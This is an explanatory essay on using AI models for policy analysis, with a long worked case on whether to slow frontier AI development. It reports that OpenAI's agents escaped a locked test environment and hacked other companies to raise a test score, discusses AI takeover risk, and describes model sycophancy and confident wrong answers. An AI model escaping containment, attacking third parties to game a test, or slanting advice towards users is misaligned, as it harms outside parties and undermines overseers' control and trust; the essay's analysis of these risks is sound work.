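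Some prompts produce more varied answers than others. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 to invent products for students. Its ideas were less varied than those from groups of people, but almost as varied when the prompt told it to list short titles first, then revise them to be bolder and more different, and then describe them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for several answers along with the probability of each made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. A technical setting that makes unlikely words more common increased variety less. When Jiang and colleagues tried one, 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7.

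All of these tests measured variety in things like stories and products, and a more varied list of considerations could still omit the one that matters. Giving the model information it lacks, such as the text of the bill or notes from an interview with an inspector, probably helps more than rewording the request.

### Sorting and splitting arguments

There is less direct evidence on structuring, but one result is encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used a model to rate thousands of conversations, including which side each argument supported, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. A ministry with 3,000 responses to a consultation could sort them the same way, provided somebody checked a sample by hand.

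The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on long office tasks that involve producing documents such as memos and spreadsheets. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was rated significantly higher for analytical quality but lower for presentation, where the older model still ranked first among all models. A reader who judged the two by polish would have preferred the weaker analysis. The tasks come from business, so the results don't show whether a model can find the crux of a policy dispute.

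AI could also reduce the labour needed to build conditional trees. The Forecasting Research Institute found that building them with people took too much labour, and ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 branches. As Astral Codex Ten points out, asking people to forecast all of these would be crazy, but an AI system could do it for a small fee. However, the quality of the estimates is a problem. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago, and in November 2026 experts there still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters.

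### AI forecasters against human experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction websites. ForecastBench uses Brier scores, here on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 before scores are adjusted for difficulty.

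The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in 2025 that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by April 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, built by Cassi AI, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

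Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In spring 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave scores on market questions of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. The July results have made those figures out of date, but a second objection, from the company's *Not So Fast*, still applies. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and have answered none of the same questions as the newest models, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each year. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

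*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points to a different problem, that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than staying close to a price that other people set, and most policy questions have no such price.

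Metaculus runs a live contest that avoids the problem of an old human sample. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of AI forecasters scored against professional human forecasters. A score of zero would mean the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
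| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. The AI team consisted of the ten best systems. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so averaging more forecasts doesn't help if most of the added ones are weak. In a separate Metaculus tournament that ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

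The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within months, and they are much faster. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But he finds that these systems are sometimes overconfident, and that they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

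AI progress is an awkward exception, given the subject of this work. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. Experts at the institute said the model then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

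### Leaning towards the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe or want. Conlon and Schwardmann studied its effects on 1,500 people, each of whom made ten decisions about topics such as investments and public policy. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a model. On average, the model gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. At that rate, a supporter of licensing might get eight arguments for it and five against, while an opponent might get the reverse.

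The conversations moved people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, though most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the opposite. They also improved people's accuracy on tasks with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations. The likely reason is that even a slanted set of arguments included things people had overlooked. Policy specialists may benefit less. The participants had only just read about each decision, whereas someone who has worked on licensing for a year probably knows the five opposing arguments already. Participants also became more confident on tasks with no right answer, where nobody could check whether their choices had improved.

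The slant can be hard to see. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts both leaving out relevant concerns and matching the user's level of certainty as forms of sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgements with their replies to users. The models rarely went from disagreement to agreement, but often softened disagreement into partial agreement, in 13% of cases for GPT-4o and 47% for a Llama model. An analyst whose plan has a fatal flaw may therefore read that it has merit but faces some challenges. Companies have since replaced several of these models, but Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 others and saw no clear trend over time.

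Presenting a draft as somebody else's may not stop a model from agreeing with it too readily. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models often moved towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user said they believed it. *SWAY* (2026) found that models generally agreed more with a position when the wording nudged them towards it, even on open debate questions, but Claude Haiku tended to move the other way when the wording was strong. A bias that can change direction is hard to correct for, so it seems safer to ask the question twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and keep the arguments from both.

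*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased sampling of evidence. This suggests that analysts should give no weight to a model's agreement if it would have agreed whether or not they were right, since the agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1. The model's argument may still be good, but the analyst has to judge it on its merits.

### Guessing

Models also give wrong answers when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that declined every question it couldn't answer correctly would score 0%. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6 Astra's rate in September was 51%, down from 92% for its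 predecessor. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October, so the September and November figures may not be comparable.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 68%, but its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was only 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. The model with the most correct answers is therefore not always the safest to rely on. An analyst who asks a model whether a statute lets the agency share trade secrets could get a confident answer about a clause that doesn't exist, so the analyst should also read the statute.

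### Questions that nobody can check soon

AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, which helped persuade the forecaster at Telling the Future that such systems can produce new insights. But no one can check whether governments should slow AI research the way a computer can check a proof. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten would like AI forecasters to identify the strategies most likely to reduce existential risk, but doesn't know whether their errors about AI progress also affect their answers about strategy.

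Researchers are looking for indirect tests. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what it causes. For long-term forecasts, Alexander suggests removing all knowledge of recent events from a model and asking it to predict them. Good results would give some reason to trust a model's predictions of a policy's effects, but they wouldn't show that it weighs freedom against safety sensibly. Jiang and colleagues found that models' ratings of answers matched people's less well when people disagreed about which answer was better, so models may be least useful as judges on contested questions.

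There is also a conflict of interest, because analysts use models to assess rules that the models' makers would have to obey. A model could favour its maker without anyone intending it, for example if the staff who rated its answers during training shared the company's view of regulation. A rival's model is a weak check, because the rival would usually face the same rules. An analyst assessing a reporting duty for AI companies may learn more by describing the same duty for chemical plants and seeing whether the model rates the objections as equally serious. There could be a good reason for a difference, but the analyst should ask for it.

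### Dividing the work

The analyst should write a list of considerations before opening a chatbot, because seeing examples first tends to narrow people's own lists, and a model's list is a large set of examples. The model can then look for omissions, taking a different perspective in each conversation, such as that of a hospital, a junior engineer or a thief. A list from a colleague who hasn't used a model is also useful. If it contains something important that is missing from the other lists, there are probably other gaps.

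A model can also draft a tree of sub-questions and merge duplicates. The analyst still has to decide which questions are cruxes, because that depends on which answers would change the recommendation.

For sub-questions that will resolve within months, such as whether the bill will pass by June, an analyst without a strong forecasting record should depart from a good AI forecast only for a specific reason. An AI estimate of whether the rule would make the world safer deserves much less deference. In both cases, the analyst should write down a probability before seeing the AI's. If the two differ widely, comparing the reasons may be more useful than averaging the numbers, because one forecast may be based on a fact the other leaves out.

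## How do these steps work on a real question, whether to slow frontier AI?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test of hacking skills. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace AI development. Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast companies develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

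On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked only for preparation, not for a slowdown, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone and nobody yet had a way to slow everyone down together.

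Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should start slowing the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that agents behaving as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage if the group were more capable. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, then trying to reach an understanding with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, supported the call. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The sponsors of three state AI laws sided with the companies, writing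 in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the aim was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training it. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

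The question "Should we slow frontier AI?" is therefore too broad for one answer. Someone can support building the tools but oppose using them, or support a short waiting period but oppose a halt.

### Collecting the considerations

Nearly everyone who favours slowing down relies on the claim that safety research needs **time**. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares research on those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf, adds in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that safety research will still need time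 even if AI systems do most of it.

The main downside of slowing frontier AI is that it would delay the benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay.

**Competition with China** is the objection politicians raise most readily, and Amodei shares it, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But the AI Futures Project, which published its proposals shortly after the July letter, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less to steal.

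Other considerations, such as the **concentration of power**, also count on both sides. In a two-part analysis of the July letter, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress worry that power could become concentrated without pacing. AI companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Fist and Khan explain that if progress accelerated, this head start could give one company a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or wealth. Carlsmith worries that pacing could also concentrate power, because an international authority strong enough to restrain everybody would have a great deal of power itself.

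**Backlash** works the same way. Carlsmith fears that badly designed restraint could turn people against AI safety without making anyone safer. Fist and Khan fear the backlash that would follow a scare the government had no plan for. Their example is a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive hospitals and scientists of computing power.

Opponents of a pause make two incompatible predictions about what would follow it. One is that progress would catch up suddenly. Carlsmith notes that restraint can build up an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that arrives all at once in a society that hasn't adapted to it. The AI Futures Project describes how companies forbidden to train models could contribute to this by generating data to train on later. The other prediction is that progress would not recover. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance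 to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI advances quickly because of investment, that investment depends on momentum, and that a pause would probably bring a long period of little funding. Either outcome might be bad, but an analyst who counts both at full weight makes a pause look worse than either critic believes.

The remaining issue is **verification**. Amodei's evaluators would have roughly an employee's access, like the supervisors some banking regulators place inside banks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that Anthropic's delay needs them because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock-market listing. The filing makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements to investors are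 legally risky, but it also makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice.

The list so far comes mostly from people at AI companies and from American researchers and commentators, so an analyst should run the usual prompts again with other people in mind. For example, a government with no frontier company might care less about who wins the race than about whether it would have any say in the rules.

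### Three claims in one letter

Fist and Khan divide the argument behind the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automating it would pose serious risks, and building an option to pace is a good way to address those risks. The division is useful because different evidence bears on each claim.

For the automation claim, Fist and Khan separate software engineering from what they call research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. The evidence on engineering is stronger. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every seven months. On taste, they cite an Anthropic experiment in which AI systems proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. These systems improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for a similar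 time, five to seven days. A simple forecast by METR predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Besides the familiar doubts about computing power and data, Fist and Khan note that success on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier ones.

The danger claim is that automation could bring forward dangers that would otherwise arrive later, and could reduce human oversight. Some dangers get worse when they come early because defence is slower than attack. A company can use a new model to find and patch software faults before criminals exploit them, but nobody can patch the human body against a new virus in the same way. Fist and Khan admit that the existing evidence makes these risks hard to evaluate, and claim only that the risks are plausible.

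They define pacing narrowly. The government would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power away from that research and towards safety work or useful products. In principle, AI could then spread through the economy faster while its most dangerous development slowed.

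This structure also shows that the letter can be right even if its first two claims are doubtful. Somebody can reasonably want the option to slow down if they think there is a fair chance that both claims are true, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. They would need to think both are probably true to want a slowdown today.

But the three claims leave out other countries. They would be the same whether China was certain to match an American slowdown or certain to ignore it.

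### What the rival does

Carlsmith's example fills this gap. In it, your country and a rival could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes and humanity survives, the world ends up somewhere between the one your country would have led and the one the rival would have led.

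Whether to rush depends on how much you mind the rival winning. Suppose a world you lead is worth 1, a world the rival leads 0.5, the world in between 0.75 and extinction 0, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These values are invented, but the risks are taken from Carlsmith.

| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
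| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

You do better by rushing if the rival rushes, but by holding back if the rival holds back, because rushing would then add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. People usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may make the situation look harder than it is, and that the mistake can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush gives the rival a reason to do so.

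The same risks can produce either game, depending on how much you value a world led by your rival. If you think that world is worth nothing, holding back together is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and rushing alone is better at 0.5. Holding back together becomes better once a rival-led world is worth more than about a ninth as much as one you lead. So two officials who accept identical estimates of extinction risk could still disagree about whether to race if one sees Chinese leadership as little better than extinction.

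The 10% figure matters as much. With the values in the table, holding back is better than rushing alone only if it lowers the risk of extinction below about 33%. If slower development would still leave a 40% chance of extinction, perhaps because researchers had no idea what to do with the extra time, rushing would be the best choice even if the rival held back.

Finally, you rarely know what the rival will do. With the values in the table, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 46%. Inspectors and other verification are valuable because they can move that chance across that threshold.

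Carlsmith cautions that real governments may fit neither game. A government that thinks the risk of losing control is imaginary will rush regardless of what others do, and wouldn't want a joint slowdown even if it could have one. He is more hopeful about companies within one country, because a government can bind all of them at once.

### How the Institute for Progress reached 23 measures

Fist, Khan and their colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. But they think that thresholds, inspectors and technical tools would take time to build, so a government that waited for certainty would have only crude measures available when it needed good ones. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore looked for steps worth taking even if the danger proves small. They required each measure to meet five criteria. It should:

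- target only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

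They found 23 measures that they think pass, in seven areas: transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, verification technology, society's resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy.

The transparency measures show how the criteria shape specific proposals. Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish more about how AI is progressing and how much of their research AI does. They would limit legal requirements to information about risk, through measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use of a model was involved. If automated research turns out to be harmless, such a law will only have added some paperwork.

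The five criteria work as a filter, so a measure that would create a dangerous regulator is rejected even if it is cheap. This avoids the problems of adding up scores. But the filter is much better at excluding serious mistakes than at showing whether the remaining measures are enough, and all 23 could be cheap and sensible but still far too weak.

The case for "prepare now, decide later" depends on whether a prepared government would act in time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that preparing loses 1 unit of value and prevents a loss of 20 if the danger is real, while slowing down at once loses 10 and prevents a loss of 30. At a 20% chance that the danger is real, preparing is worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 and slowing is worth 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4. Preparing is better than slowing until the chance reaches 90%, if the government is certain to act in time. If it would do so only half the time,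 preparing prevents an average loss of 10 instead of 20, and slowing at once becomes the better choice above 45%. Someone who doubts that governments can act on a warning therefore has a reason to slow down earlier, though probably also a reason to worry about how governments would carry out the slowdown.

### The case for slowing down harder

The AI Futures Project considers pacing only as a way to reduce existential risk, and it starts from a much higher estimate of that risk. In August, it proposed four options for the United States and suggested starting with the simplest.

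The government could order a pause, for instance by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. It could then let them resume development under quotas, perhaps 70% of computing power for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for making models more capable. To stop companies from disguising other work as safety research, the government would require them to publish nearly everything the 25% produced. A company that cheated would then be giving its competitors research it had paid for.

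An alternative to quotas would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress most if AI were about to improve itself very quickly, and hardly at all if that fear were exaggerated, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to object. The public could also use new models before the company's own researchers did, which addresses Fist and Khan's worry about companies' hidden head start. But Chinese developers could learn from those public models too.

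The last option is a legal limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. For illustration, the project supposes that unrestrained development would bring a 75% chance of AI takeover and that the limit could reduce this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. A 1% monthly limit still allows a large total risk, because three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would produce a combined risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If the rules stretched those 18 months to three years, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.5% to keep the total near 40%. The project notes that American regulators allow a catastrophic failure in an aircraft at most once in a billion flight-hours.

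By December the project's advice was stronger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. The project's "AI 2040: Plan A" had already described a joint pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says that plan is a bit like a fairy tale in its hopes for world leaders, but accepts one of its main premises, that today's AI could support years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped.

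### The case against slowing down

Objections based on China or clumsy regulation are about how a slowdown would go wrong. A more fundamental objection is that even a well-run slowdown would kill people. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to the slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

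In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Launching it would therefore increase average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. This figure, which has alarmed readers, applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's other models account for safety improving with time, people valuing extra centuries less than extra decades, and people caring more about the near future. In these models, accepting a high risk is still often best, and giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best launch date earlier.

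The choice in 2026 is about when to build superintelligence, and on that question the argument weighs less against slowing than it first appears. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worth it on a simple count of lives if the extra safety work cuts the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If a delay of a few years could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's illustration, it would easily be worth it on the same count. Bostrom himself often finds that the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

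Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only what is good for people who already exist. In the forum version, he warns that he has left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and that other factors would affect the best date overall. A reply in the comments, apparently from Bostrom, adds that he wouldn't endorse the restricted view all things considered. He also allows that effective anti-ageing treatments from other sources would push the best date back considerably, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent.

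wolajacy's argument is harder to answer with a short delay, because it denies that a delay would stay short. If a pause ended the current wave of investment, the choice really would be close to now or never, and Bostrom's 97% would become more relevant. But the argument needs evidence that investment would collapse and stay low even though the technology worked and customers wanted it. A slowdown that allowed companies to go on selling their existing models would also disrupt investment less than a complete halt.

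### Where the verdicts part

Whether AI could bring enormous benefits is not a crux. Amodei, Bostrom and the Institute for Progress all expect them, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor that his group was "not exactly de-growthers".

The main crux is how much risk a given delay removes. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would have much less reason to insist on a deal if he came to believe that one year was enough. If Amodei came to believe that the work would take ten years, a purely domestic slowdown would no longer achieve what he wants. The apparent clash of values between Bostrom and Häggström also partly depends on how much risk a delay removes. If a year of delay removes five percentage points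 of risk, people who count only the living and people who also count future generations should both want it, but they would disagree if it removed only a tenth of a point.

A second crux is what China would do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. One way they follow it is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of that gap. On these figures, Chinese progress would also slow if America slowed down.

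That estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, so ChinaTalk's article and the Institute's own recommendations are not independent evidence about China's dependence. The article also distinguishes slower development from slower release. If American companies kept developing models at the same speed but waited six months to release them, China would have less to learn from, and the lead might grow. But the companies would then be using models that nobody else had seen, which is the concentration of power that Fist and Khan fear.

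The third crux is whether a government that prepares now would act in time later. The Institute's approach depends on being fairly confident that the government would. If it wouldn't, Lifland's preference for pausing first makes more sense.

### Whose regret is low?

The Institute calls its measures low-regret, and one way to test that claim is to judge each measure as someone who disagrees with the Institute would.

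Transparency does well under different views of the danger. Someone who doubts the danger could use the published facts to show that progress was slower than companies claimed, and someone who fears it would get an earlier warning. A person mainly worried about China might object that rivals would learn from what companies published. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading companies in both countries probably know most of the technical measurements already. They would also let companies withhold real breakthroughs.

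People who agree with wolajacy that a pause would be a disaster have reason to dislike verification technology, even though it looks equally harmless, because it makes a pause easier to enforce. In general, keeping an option open has a downside for anyone who thinks somebody will use it badly.

The hardest case is extending America's lead over China. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. A commenter on Fist and Khan's analysis objected that this seemed to mean continuing to accelerate the research that pacing is supposed to restrain. The objection is right when the lead comes from improving American models faster. On the AI Futures Project's assumptions, faster improvement brings the dangerous period closer, and a few extra months of lead don't make up for that if making AI safe takes years.

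The government could also lengthen the lead by slowing China down, for example by preventing theft and distillation. The AI Futures Project would do the same if negotiations failed, so this approach has wider support. But it isn't low-regret for someone who thinks a deal with China is essential. In Carlsmith's example, cooperation depends on each country expecting the other to show restraint, and a policy openly aimed at staying ahead makes that harder to believe. The *Global Times* had already dismissed Amodei's much softer proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

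The Institute's own criteria rule out measures that disadvantage more cautious countries, so extending the American lead passes only if the United States is the more cautious country. An American official would probably assume that it is, but a Chinese official would not. Whether the measure is low-regret or high-regret therefore depends on whose assumptions are used, which is a reason to consider it separately from the rest of the package.

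### What the evidence since August supports

The **automation** claim has gained the most support. Fist and Khan noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent acceleration. But in November METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic, and that report led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that METR's estimate covers "well specified tasks". The estimate is therefore strong evidence about engineering but weaker evidence about research taste, where the August evidence was already less clear. Mowshowitz warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

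If automation is closer, preparing becomes more urgent, but planning to decide later becomes riskier. A government that expected full automation in 2032 could spend two years building expertise, while one that expects it next year may have to choose among the tools it already has.

The evidence on **danger** has grown too, though mostly from one event. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificing themselves for the group. He fears that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Fist and Khan report milder incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It matters for this question whether the cause was an uncontrollable technology or careless companies, though Alberto considers that irrelevant. Companies could fix poor testing environments without slowing down, but if capable models tend to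 behave this way whenever it helps them score well, researchers need time to learn how to prevent it. Careless companies would have had such incidents in either case, so we can't tell from the incidents alone which explanation is right. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause, but that is a well-informed person's forecast, not a further observation of dangerous behaviour.

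The claim that an **option to pace** would help has had its first practical test, and the early estimates of its effect are small. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes a similar estimate for superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
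|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| Waiting 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |
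| Waiting 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The 14-day estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The delays are modest because research continues during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reached a similar conclusion without a model. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, so 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. The agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same organisation's model. If that model is wrong about how strongly research depends on the newest AI, both sets of figures are wrong.

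Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. If Anthropic starts a training run six weeks late, it could lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI but postpone dangerous AI by only a few days, because its other research goes on. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that a company will accept some commercial risk for safety, but poor evidence that voluntary delays can provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Even the 60-day wait would provide much less than that.

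Counting days also misses part of the purpose, because Anthropic delayed the run to improve its security and alignment work. If it uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, a forecast of when capabilities arrive won't include that benefit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, which is the assumption behind the delay, though he agrees that they solve most of the problems of today's systems.

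There is also a little evidence on coordination. Soon after Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators to Anthropic, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei reports that the White House has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, although Trump had rejected a slowdown. None of this has yet required a government or a rival company to slow down. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Outsiders will learn more from that decision if the evaluators inside Anthropic can confirm when training started and what the company had fixed by then.
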